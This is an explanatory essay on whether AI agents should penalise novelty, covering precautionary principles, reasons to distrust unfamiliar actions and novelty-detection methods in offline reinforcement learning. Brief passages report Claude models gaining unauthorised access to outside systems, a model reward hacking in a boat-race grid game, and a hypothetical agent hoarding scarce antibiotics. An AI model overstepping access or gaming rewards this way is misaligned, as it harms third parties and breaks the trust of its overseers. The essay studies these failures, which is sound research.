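# Should AI agents treat novelty itself as a hazard?

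## What strong precaution says about new things

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on possible harms before science has settled whether they are real. It developed in European environmental policy in the 1970s and 1980s. Its stronger versions, known as strong precaution, restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until its proponent shows that it is safe. A few researchers have similarly designed AI agents to avoid anything unprecedented, even without evidence that it is dangerous.

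Suppose a hospital puts such an agent in charge of its medicine supply. The pharmacy has used the same ordering plan for years. When a drug's stock falls to a set level, it orders enough to bring the stock back up. The agent can keep that plan or switch to an untried one that is expected to reduce shortages and waste. Nobody has found anything wrong with the new plan. Should its newness alone count against it?

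Kaur and Prakash (2026) studied something close to this choice in *Learning to replenish*. They trained a program to set medicine orders and compared it in simulation with the classical reordering rule. In one setting, with a target of meeting 90 per cent of demand, the program's average reward was 33,900 and the classical rule's was 10,520. They also tested the program on 52 weeks of records from one hospital and its two pharmacies, but there they compared it only with other learning programs. No patient's medicine depended on the results, so a hospital manager reading the paper would see good results but no precedent for relying on the program.

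Kaur and Prakash work in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning with its own vocabulary. An agent, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, is a system that observes its environment and acts on it. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the standard aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total:

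V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, R is the reward, and E is the expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The medicine agent's reward is sales income minus the costs of ordering, storage, emergency orders and disposal, with a penalty when the pharmacy meets too little of the demand.

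The formula doesn't refer to precedent, so a designer who wants a novelty-averse agent has to add something, such as a penalty or a ban on new actions. For example, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, with high probability, never itself causes an event that isn't in its recorded history. The designer also has to define "new", because whether something is new depends on how it is described and on what the agent, or the people it learns from, have encountered or done before. The untried ordering plan is new as a plan, but every drug and supplier in it may be familiar.

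### Rio and Wingspread

The standard example of weak precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason "for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

This removes one excuse for delay, but a government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or would not work. Say a pharmacist suspects that the new ordering plan could leave the hospital without insulin during a flu wave, but cannot prove it, and asks for a modest reserve stock. Under a rule like Rio's, the hospital board can still adopt the plan, but it cannot refuse the reserve just because the pharmacist lacks proof.

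The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak versions of the principle a truism, but a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a serious problem.

The Wingspread statement is stronger. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on it in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, according to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Whenever "an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", the statement calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the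 burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

Unlike Rio, this rule doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it has no condition about cost. It also creates a duty to act, whereas Rio only ruled out a reason for not acting. If the pharmacist raises the same worry under this rule, the hospital has to respond even if the feared shortage would be minor, and the plan's developer has the burden of proof. Sunstein points out that the weight of this burden depends on what the developer must show. Some advocates set a very high standard. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that risky activities with uncertain effects should wait "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

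The Wingspread participants complained that the usual official methods of weighing risks and costs give "new products and technologies" the benefit of the doubt, leaving victims with the hard task of proving what hurt them. But withdrawing the benefit of the doubt from a new product is a smaller step than counting its newness as a harm. Their statement also calls for examining every alternative, "including no action", so the hospital's usual plan would be examined alongside the new one. Like the Rio Declaration, the statement applies only once somebody has a possible harm in mind.

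### Three ways to make the rule stronger

The philosopher Jonathan Hughes has put the different versions of the precautionary principle into one general form: if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity will cause harm worse than S, take action A. A regulator or an agent's designer can set E, S and A separately.

Lowering E lets weaker evidence trigger the rule. A hospital with a high E would act only after another hospital using the plan had reported empty shelves. With a lower E, a simulated shortage would be enough, and with a very low E, so would a plausible account of how a shortage might happen. Lowering S lets smaller harms trigger the rule, so that it covers a ward waiting a day for paracetamol as well as patients dying for lack of insulin. Making A harsher might mean banning the plan instead of keeping a reserve stock or trying the plan on a single medicine. Each of these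 changes makes the rule stronger if the other two settings stay the same. When the settings of two rules differ in opposite directions, such as when one demands better evidence and the other a graver harm, it may be impossible to say which rule is stronger.

The case for a low E is that proof can come too late. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), in *The Precautionary Principle*, a newsletter from Wingspread's organisers, give the example of smoking. Many smokers died before scientists had shown conclusively that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Others had already quit because of a growing suspicion that they did, and acting on that incomplete evidence was the better policy.

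For A, Sunstein borrows a classification from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. Under the mildest version, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. The second adds a margin of safety, which keeps the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology, and the fourth prohibits the activity, but both of these lapse if the activity's supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. For the hospital, the four versions might mean permission to hold a reserve stock, a cap on how far orders may fall, a requirement to run the plan only with the best monitoring on the market, and a ban.

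The settings can also depend on each other. A 1995 declaration by the European Seas at Risk conference, which Sunstein quotes, says that if an activity's worst case is bad enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is enough to stop it. Under this rule, E falls as the possible harm rises, which is much easier to defend than a low E for everything.

### The limiting case

If E is lowered far enough, "nobody has done this before" becomes sufficient evidence, and every new action triggers the rule. S no longer excludes any new action either, since nobody can rule out a harm of a given size from an action with no record. The only remaining choice is how harsh A should be. The rule then treats novelty as a hazard, meaning that being new counts against an action by itself, whatever else is known. The hospital's new ordering plan would attract the penalty on its first day, even if no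 pharmacist had worried about it.

Among official texts, the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 probably comes closest to treating novelty itself as a hazard. In the passage that Sunstein quotes, it says that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Hardly anyone fully understands the effects of something untried, so a literal reader could use those words against almost any innovation. They would also apply to many old activities, which suggests that the drafters were concerned about ignorance rather than newness.

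| Rule | Evidence that triggers it (E) | Harm that counts (S) | Action (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Short of full scientific certainty | Serious or irreversible damage | No delay to cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Some causal links not yet established | Any harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
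| Stewart's prohibition | An uncertain potential for harm | Substantial harm | A ban until supporters show no appreciable risk |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Effects not fully understood | Adverse effects of any size | Do not proceed |
| Novelty as a hazard | The action is new | Any harm that nobody can rule out | A penalty or a ban |

Most defenders of precaution do not go as far as the bottom row. The fact sheet in Raffensperger and colleagues calls for action when "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" gives good reason to believe that something may be harmful. The European Commission, which adopted the principle in 2000, wants officials to identify potentially negative effects and evaluate them scientifically before invoking it. Even Sunstein, who argues against strong precaution, includes a minimum of scientific plausibility in his version of it "to avoid palpable absurdity".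 He argues that even with this threshold, strong precaution forbids every option, including inaction.

Defenders of strong precaution have also put much of their effort into things that are already in use. Tickner, writing in the same newsletter as the fact sheet, cites a finding that 71 per cent of some 3,000 high-priority industrial chemicals, all already made in large volumes, lacked even minimal screening data. The newsletter's model law, the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, requires firms that use certain established chemicals to look for ways to use less of them, including substitutes. Between 1990 and 1995, according to a body set up to support the programme, firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 20 per cent and their emissions by more than two-thirds. A rule that penalised novelty itself would have discouraged such substitutions, because a replacement may lack the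 precedent that the old chemical has.

### Novelty as evidence and novelty as a hazard

A more modest view treats novelty as evidence that an action may do harm, which other evidence can outweigh. People who hold this view will often behave like people who treat novelty itself as a hazard, because both hold back from an untried plan at first. But only those who treat novelty as a hazard would still hold back once good evidence showed the new action to be safe.

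Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the hospital's usual plan is certain to be worth 100 a month, while the new plan is worth 130 if it works and −100 if it fails. If the probability of failure is p, the new plan's expected value is 130(1 − p) − 100p, or 130 − 230p. This is higher than the usual plan's value whenever p is below about 13 per cent.

An agent that treats novelty as evidence might start from the record of other untried ordering plans and put p at 20 per cent. The new plan is then worth 84, and the agent keeps the old one. Later a careful study lowers p to 1 per cent, which raises the new plan's value to 127.7, and the agent switches. An agent that treats novelty as a hazard does the same calculation but then subtracts a fixed penalty for newness, say 40. After the study it values the new plan at 87.7 and keeps the old one. Even if it became certain that the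 new plan would work, it would value that plan at only 90.

Both agents had a figure for p, but often no trustworthy figure exists. Economists and decision theorists reserve "risk" for uncertainty with usable probabilities, as with dice or a drug with a long record of weekly demand. When no well-founded probabilities are available, they speak of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Machine-learning researchers often use that label more loosely, for any uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, as *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) does.

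An agent facing Knightian uncertainty has no weights for the possibilities, so it cannot average over them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that instead picks the action with the best worst case among the possibilities it admits. Suppose the hospital knows only that p lies between 1 and 30 per cent. At 30 per cent the new plan is worth 61, so the agent keeps the old one. If research narrows the range to between 0 and 5 per cent, the new plan's worst case rises to 118.5 and the agent switches. Such an agent can look as timid as one that penalises novelty, but it is responding to what it does not know, and evidence can change its choice.

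An agent that treats novelty as a hazard in itself can still seem to pass the test if its fixed penalty for novelty is small enough for large benefits to outweigh it. A cleaner test is to offer the agent a familiar plan and a new one that good evidence shows to be equally safe and useful. The agent will still prefer the familiar plan if it treats novelty as a hazard in itself, but has no reason to if it treats novelty only as evidence of risk.

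The test is also limited because the most convincing evidence about a plan usually comes from running it, and a plan that has been run is no longer new, at least under that description. The test therefore applies only to evidence available before there is any precedent, such as simulations or an understanding of how the plan works. Kaur and Prakash report results of this kind. It is fair to ask how far a year of one hospital's records should reassure another hospital, but the answer matters to an agent only if it could lower the penalty.

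Drug approval shows that regulators can be very cautious about new things without treating novelty itself as a hazard. Raffensperger and colleagues cite it as an existing case of precaution, because a manufacturer must demonstrate that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. This requirement applies even if nobody has identified a specific danger. Once trials show that the drug meets it, the regulator no longer counts the drug's newness against it.

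## Why an unfamiliar action might deserve suspicion

Most people would hesitate to use an untried plan to order a hospital's medicines, even if they couldn't name anything wrong with it. Four arguments support that hesitation, based on what has survived so far, how small risks of ruin add up, the limits of instructions, and what the present state of the world reveals about people's wishes. All four give some reason to treat novelty as evidence of danger, but it is much harder to conclude from any of them that novelty is a hazard in itself.

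### What has already survived

The hospital has used its usual ordering plan for years, and the managers would probably have dropped it if it had kept causing disasters. The new plan hasn't been tested this way.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make this argument about genetically engineered crops in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nature has tried trillions of small variations over three billion years, and life has survived. Traditional crop breeding is similar, since a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. A genetically engineered crop can cover much of a country without going through that process. Their claim about nature is only that "its longer track record means smaller uncertainty", not that it is kind or that its solutions are the best available.

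Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much a record of success lowers the chance of failure. If an agent starts with no idea how often a plan fails, and the plan then works n times in a row, the chance that it fails next time is 1/(n + 2). For a plan with no record, this is one half, which is too high for most new plans because people usually know something about similar ones. After ten years of monthly success, or 120 successes in a row, it is 1/122, or about 0.8 per cent.

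A record is a guide to the future only if conditions stay roughly the same. Taleb and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crash, which followed two decades of calm data that had misled people who relied on them. Survival also shows less than it may seem to, since the usual plan could be wasting medicine every month without ever causing a disaster. And if life on Earth had ended, nobody would be around to notice, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than trillions of trials would otherwise be.

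This argument supports treating novelty as evidence of risk. A track record is data, and other data can partly substitute for it, such as ten years of records from a similar hospital that already uses the new plan.

### Small chances of ruin

By "ruin", Taleb and colleagues mean a loss that rules out any recovery, like that of a gambler who has nothing left to bet or a species that has gone extinct. Researchers who study AI agents call such a state a trap. If each action has a probability p of causing ruin, and the actions are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

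P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over 5,000 actions it is more than 99 per cent. Somebody who approves every action because 0.1 per cent looks small will eventually have accepted near-certain ruin. This matters for software because an agent that reviews 500 medicines a week makes 26,000 decisions a year.

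Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite, since the loss extends over all future time. Any real chance of ruin then outweighs any finite benefit. They apply this reasoning only to harm that could spread through a whole system, and they leave vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A shortage at one hospital would fall outside their principle, however bad it was for the patients. If every hospital in a country used the same agent, a single mistake could leave them all short of supplies at once, which is closer to what they fear.

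But the formula contains no term for novelty. If the usual plan also had a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each time, its cumulative chance of ruin would reach 63 per cent just as quickly. Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes this worse, because any two plans that carry some chance of ruin come out equally bad and the agent can't choose between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating ordinary natural risks as having practically zero probability because, they argue, the Earth has survived them for so long. So the ruin argument's bias against new things comes from the argument about survival. Whether a particular crop has any real chance of causing ruin is also a question for biologists, not probability theory.

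Surviving an action also lowers the estimate of its danger. Suppose an agent thinks a new action is 90 per cent likely to be harmless and 10 per cent likely to be dangerous, and that a dangerous action has a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin on each use. The first use then carries a 0.1 per cent risk. If every use carried that same risk independently, the total chance of ruin over 1,000 uses would be about 63 per cent. It is actually about 10 per cent, because a harmless action stays harmless however often the agent repeats it. After 300 safe uses, the risk of the next one has fallen to about 0.005 per cent.

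Taleb and colleagues would say that treating an action as safe because it has caused no harm so far commits the Russian roulette fallacy. They are right about roulette, where the odds are known and fixed, so surviving a round teaches the player nothing about the risk. They are also right that a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. An action with a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster per use has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. But when the agent doesn't know the odds, a safe record should still lower its estimate of the risk, if only slowly.

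The argument still gives a good reason to limit how many new actions an agent tries. An agent that tries 1,000 different new actions, each with its own unknown danger, faces the 63 per cent risk, while an agent that tries one and sticks with it does not. But the risk depends on p, the chance that a new action is harmful, and evidence can change p. If careful study reduced it from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the total risk from all 1,000 actions would be about 0.1 per cent.

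### Instructions outside the conditions they were written for

An agent can also go wrong in a new situation because its instructions no longer express what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector gives a meaningless output, which the reward function turns into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into the lava.

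Their solution is for the robot to treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and only for the conditions she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot assumes that:

P(Alice writes this reward, given what she truly wants) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the written reward would serve Alice's true wishes in the environment she designed it for, and β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. In a world without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's choice. A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty will go around lava, as the paper's robot did in simulation. It would also go around a harmless patch of clover until Alice told it clover was fine.

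The medicine agent's reward could fail in a similar way. It counts sales income, several kinds of cost and unmet demand, which may be enough while suppliers can always deliver. But in a national shortage of an antibiotic, the agent might protect its score by buying all the remaining stock, because the reward doesn't count patients in other hospitals.

According to *GIFT* (2026), which deals with robots that learn rewards from people, a learned reward may give "arbitrary or misleading values to novel states". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related failure, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that earned reward only in training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case in which instructions no longer matched the conditions they were written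 for. Testers told Claude, the company's AI model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, where breaking into computers would have been harmless, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

However, a reward can be wrong even in familiar conditions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models, mostly from 2025, on small grid games. One game is meant to be a boat race, but it rewards the player for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the reward, and scored 12.7 on a hidden measure of progress around the track, while a model that completed laps scored 48.4. The designers had planted this flaw on purpose, and it showed up without any change in conditions.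 In another game, which tests behaviour when the layout changes, all four models had average scores below zero out of a possible 40 or so, even though the reward matched the goal. GPT-5-mini sometimes misjudged its position relative to the lava. So an unfamiliar situation can reduce an agent's competence as well as the accuracy of its instructions.

Ordinary instructions leave a lot out too. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements, such as respecting somebody's privacy, which a model could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3 per cent of the tasks.

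Of the four arguments, this one best explains why an agent might distrust its own calculations in a new situation. A simulation can show that the new ordering plan will reduce shortages, but it measures success with the same reward function that may have stopped working. More simulation results won't help, because the agent needs evidence about what people want, which someone may have to supply. Once the agent has that evidence, the reason for suspicion goes away, so this is still a case of novelty as evidence.

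### What people have already arranged

The present state of the world is evidence about what people want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that an agent's side effects will probably be bad on average, because they tend to disturb "a status quo state that may reflect human preferences". In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) similarly argue that people want chores done because they want their house to be different from how it is now, but that most of the ways it could be different are worse.

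Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a method. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. The robot considers different things she might care about, θ, and works out how likely each would be to leave the room in its present state, s₀:

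p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every past that ends in s₀, of the probability of that past given θ

An intact vase in the way of a short cut is evidence that Alice minds breaking vases, because otherwise she would probably have taken the short cut and broken it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately avoided the carpet.

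In small simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues compared their robot with one that was penalised for any departure from the initial state, a penalty closely related to one on novelty. Both robots spared the vase. But when the room contained a moving toy train, the penalised robot broke the train to keep it in the same place. In another test, the train needed a fresh battery. The penalised robot let the train run down unless its task explicitly rewarded a working train, because replacing the battery counted as a departure. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left the moving train alone and replaced the battery. However, it knew exactly how its simulated world worked, which no robot in a real house would. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relied less on such knowledge. Their program could work out how to balance on one leg from a single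 snapshot of a simulated animal doing so.

The medicine agent could reason in the same way about an antidote that the pharmacy almost never uses. The stock expires every year, and somebody pays to replace it. If the agent considered only the disposal costs, it would stop ordering the antidote. If it also asked how the antidote came to be there, it would conclude that somebody wants it on the shelf.

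Inferring what people want from how they have left things can be unreliable. A bottle of cough syrup may be on a shelf only because nobody has got round to throwing it away. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so the mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like it to be. Shah and colleagues found that when their robot knew Alice's route had never taken her near a vase, it learned nothing about her preferences from the vase being intact, and broke it. They also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so a search for signs of human effort would miss that preference.

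This argument also treats novelty as evidence, but that evidence is more about changes to the world than about new actions. A completely new way of counting stock may leave every box where it was, but clearing a shelf can destroy something people want, even though it is a familiar action.

### Unknown harms and unknown benefits

A supporter of the new ordering plan could reply that an unknown benefit is just as possible as an unknown harm. Perhaps the plan will save a patient in a way nobody has imagined.

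In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to handle such claims, which he calls mere possibility arguments. In the negative version, the reasoning is that nobody should do A because it can lead to something bad, and in the positive version, that someone should do A because it can lead to something good. Anyone can make endless arguments of both kinds, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

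Some arguments from a mere possibility are still good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but "it can be loaded" is enough reason to stop. Someone might also argue for ending research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

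Hansson proposes two tests to separate the good arguments from the bad. An argument fails the test of alternative effects if the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. It fails the test of alternative causes if something just as bad is equally plausible without the action. The pistol warning passes both, since pulling the trigger offers no benefit comparable to a life, and the visitor is not equally likely to be shot if he puts the gun down. The argument against the drug devices fails the first test because of the possible cures. It may also fail the second, if the drugs patients would take instead could have late toxic effects.

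The vaguest complaint about the hospital's new plan is that it might do some harm nobody has thought of. This complaint fails the test of alternative effects because the plan might equally prevent such a harm. It also fails the test of alternative causes because the usual plan might do unforeseen harm too. A supporter's appeal to some unimagined benefit fails both tests for the same reasons, so neither side has made a case yet.

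Breaking the tie requires showing that newness makes harm more plausible than benefit, or more plausible than it is under the usual plan. The four arguments can do this to some extent. For example, the usual plan has a record, and unplanned changes to an arrangement people have chosen are more likely to make it worse than better. The stakes may also be unequal. In the invented figures used earlier, the hospital would gain 30 a month if the new plan succeeded and lose 200 if it failed. At even odds, the new plan would be worth 15 a month on average, compared with 100 for the usual one.

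But each of these replies depends on facts about the case, and better facts can overturn it. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each with one preliminary study, where the first looks likely to cause cancer and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumed the worst about both would spend as much effort controlling the second as the first, ignoring what little evidence there is. Tomasik still favours great caution with unprecedented technologies such as molecular manufacturing, but because of the damage they might do and how long it might last, rather than their novelty. Hansson, similarly, lists novelty as only one of several signs that an unknown danger deserves attention.

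The pharmacist's worry that a flu wave could leave patients without insulin is more specific, and it passes both tests, at least if the new plan saves money by stocking less insulin. A smaller stock has no equally plausible benefit that matters as much as those patients' lives. The usual plan could also run out, but it is less likely to because it keeps more in reserve. Neither reason depends on the plan being new, and the hospital can address the worry by keeping the old insulin reserve and using the new plan for everything else.

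## How an agent can tell that something is new

An agent that avoids novelty has to measure it first, and the result depends on how the designer describes the agent's actions. Suppose the medicine agent is about to order 900 vials of insulin from the hospital's usual supplier. If the description includes the date, the time and the exact stock of all 500 medicines, the order is new, but so was every earlier order when the pharmacy placed it. If the description is just "an order for a medicine", the pharmacy has placed tens of thousands. An intermediate description, such as "an insulin order more than twice the usual size", might fit no earlier order, and a pharmacist would want to know that.

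If an agent describes situations in full detail, every action leads to something new, so a penalty on novelty applies equally to all actions and can't affect the agent's choice. If it describes them as vaguely as possible, nothing counts as new and the penalty never applies. Cohen and Hutter point out that a weak agent in a simple environment could get by repeating only what it had seen its mentor do in the same state, but in a complex environment the same state rarely recurs. A useful measure of novelty therefore has to treat some different situations as alike.

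### Counting

The simplest measure is a visit count, n(s, a), the number of times action a appears in the records for situation s. Researchers usually turn it into a novelty score proportional to 1/√n, because uncertainty about an average shrinks at that rate as examples accumulate. An action with 100 precedents scores a tenth as much as an action with one.

In any large environment the count is almost always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a "pseudo-count", which they derive from a model that assigns a probability to each situation. They note the probability ρ that the model gives a situation, let the model learn from one more example of it, and note the new probability ρ′. If the situation were one that had come up N times in n observations, the two numbers would be:

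ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more example of a situation raises the model's probability for it from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 1, because the model still had a lot to learn about that situation. If the probability rises only to 1.01 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 99.

Bellemare and colleagues tried this on *Freeway*, a video game about guiding a chicken across a busy road. Their program left the chicken at the bottom of the screen for 250,000 frames, sent it upwards for 250,000, then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. But it also rose slowly while the chicken was standing still, because much of the screen looks the same whether the chicken is at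 the bottom or the top. A model that counts a second crossing as similar to the first will also count some situations as similar that a person would not.

Another approach is to sort situations into a limited number of kinds and count how often each occurs. A plain grid does this badly, because dividing each of 20 measurements into ten bands makes 10²⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty, and two almost identical situations can fall into different cells. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a network to summarise each situation and action as a short string of labels, and then counted the strings. Each label comes from a "codebook" of 256 patterns, so using four codebooks rather than one raises the number of kinds of situation and action that can be told apart from 256 to about 4.3 billion.

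### Disagreement and prediction error

An agent can also measure novelty without counting. One way is to train several models on the same records, starting each from different random settings, and see how far their predictions differ. The models tend to agree about cases like those in the records, because they were all trained to fit them, and to differ elsewhere. Ten models predicting next week's insulin shortage should give similar answers after a normal order, but their answers may be far apart after an order for 900 vials.

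Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use the standard deviation of the models' predictions as the novelty score. In their example, an agent chooses between two slot machines but has records for only one. The models' predictions varied about ten times as much for the machine without records as for the other.

Running many models is expensive, and random network distillation needs only two networks. The designer gives one of them random settings and never changes them, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The other network learns to reproduce those outputs on the recorded data. Since the outputs follow no rule that it could work out in advance, it should match them only near examples it has trained on. The novelty score is the squared gap between the two:

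b(s, a) = ‖f(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f̄ is the fixed network and f is the trained one. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) uses recorded data from an expert, so the score measures how far the agent has strayed from what the expert did.

### One score, two signs

Researchers first developed these scores to make agents seek out novelty. An agent that gets no reward until it has done many things right may never find the solution by chance, so designers add the score to its reward as a bonus. One notorious example was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game full of traps, on which most published agents scored close to zero. With a pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

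In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtract a novelty bonus from the agent's reward instead of adding it. Their agents learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything for themselves. Such an agent estimates the long-term value, Q, of each action partly from the value of the best action it could take next. For actions outside the records, these estimates are guesses, and some are far too high. Because the agent looks for the best next action, it tends to pick the overestimated ones. An agent that could try those actions would soon discover the mistake, but this one builds further estimates on it.

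Subtracting the novelty score from the recorded rewards would achieve very little, since every recorded action is familiar. Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract it where the untried actions come in:

value of (s, a) = r + γ × the highest value of [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)] over the next actions a′

In this formula, r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the pharmacy's records contain no insulin order above 500 vials, the penalty stops an unfounded, high estimate of the reward from leading the agent to order 900.

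This penalty is based on the idea that novelty is evidence of an unreliable estimate. The penalty is cruder than that idea, because more records of large insulin orders would reduce it but a pharmacist's sound argument that the order was safe would not.

### How well the penalty works

Most tests of anti-exploration use D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated tasks such as making a robot run. On its scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores roughly 100. Chen and colleagues' label-counting agent averaged 83.3 over 15 running and hopping data sets. They list 82.3 for a random-network agent and 78.5 for one that counts cells on a grid. The random-network agent comes from *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), where its results were close to those of methods that need 20 to 500 networks.

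The differences between the top scores probably mean little. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) notes that recent methods have largely saturated D4RL when they can use all of its data. The scores still show that an agent can learn good behaviour from records alone while a novelty penalty discourages it from taking untried actions.

The strength of the penalty matters more than the choice of score. Ni and colleagues built an agent with no novelty penalty, then added penalties based on disagreement among 100 models and increased their strength. They also used NeoRL, a benchmark whose records cover a narrower range of behaviour.

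| Strength of the penalty | D4RL, average over 12 tasks | NeoRL, average over 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

They had tuned the agent's other settings without a penalty, which probably makes the penalties look somewhat worse than they are. The effects also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one hopping task, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties were most harmful where the recorded behaviour was poor, significantly worsening results on six of eight such data sets. Where the records included expert behaviour, heavy penalties mostly made little difference.

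In the slot machine example, the machine in the records pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays that machine, even if the other one pays out every time. Without a penalty, Ni and colleagues' agent tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on whichever is better. It loses a little when the unknown machine is worse and gains much more when that machine is better. But some experiments with a hospital's insulin can do lasting harm, unlike a few bad plays on a slot machine.

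### How the detectors fail

A penalty for unfamiliar actions depends on how accurately the agent scores unfamiliarity, and the scores fail in several ways. Chen and colleagues' agent failed to learn with one or two codebooks, because too many different actions got the same label and it could not tell which were unfamiliar. Four codebooks worked about as well as eight. But even with eight, training failed when the researchers left out a step that spreads the data across the available patterns. Without that step, the network used only about 60 per cent of the patterns, so a system may distinguish actions less finely than its number of codebooks suggests.

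How well random networks detect novelty depends on small design choices. Rezaeifar and colleagues tried them and found that the score hardly separated recorded actions from others. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test and found that the score separated them well. The only relevant difference they found in the published code was that the earlier team's trained network had two fewer layers than the fixed one, which may have left it unable to match the fixed network even on familiar data. They couldn't confirm that this was the cause. They also found that a trained network larger than the fixed one sometimes matched it on data it had never seen, which makes new actions look familiar.

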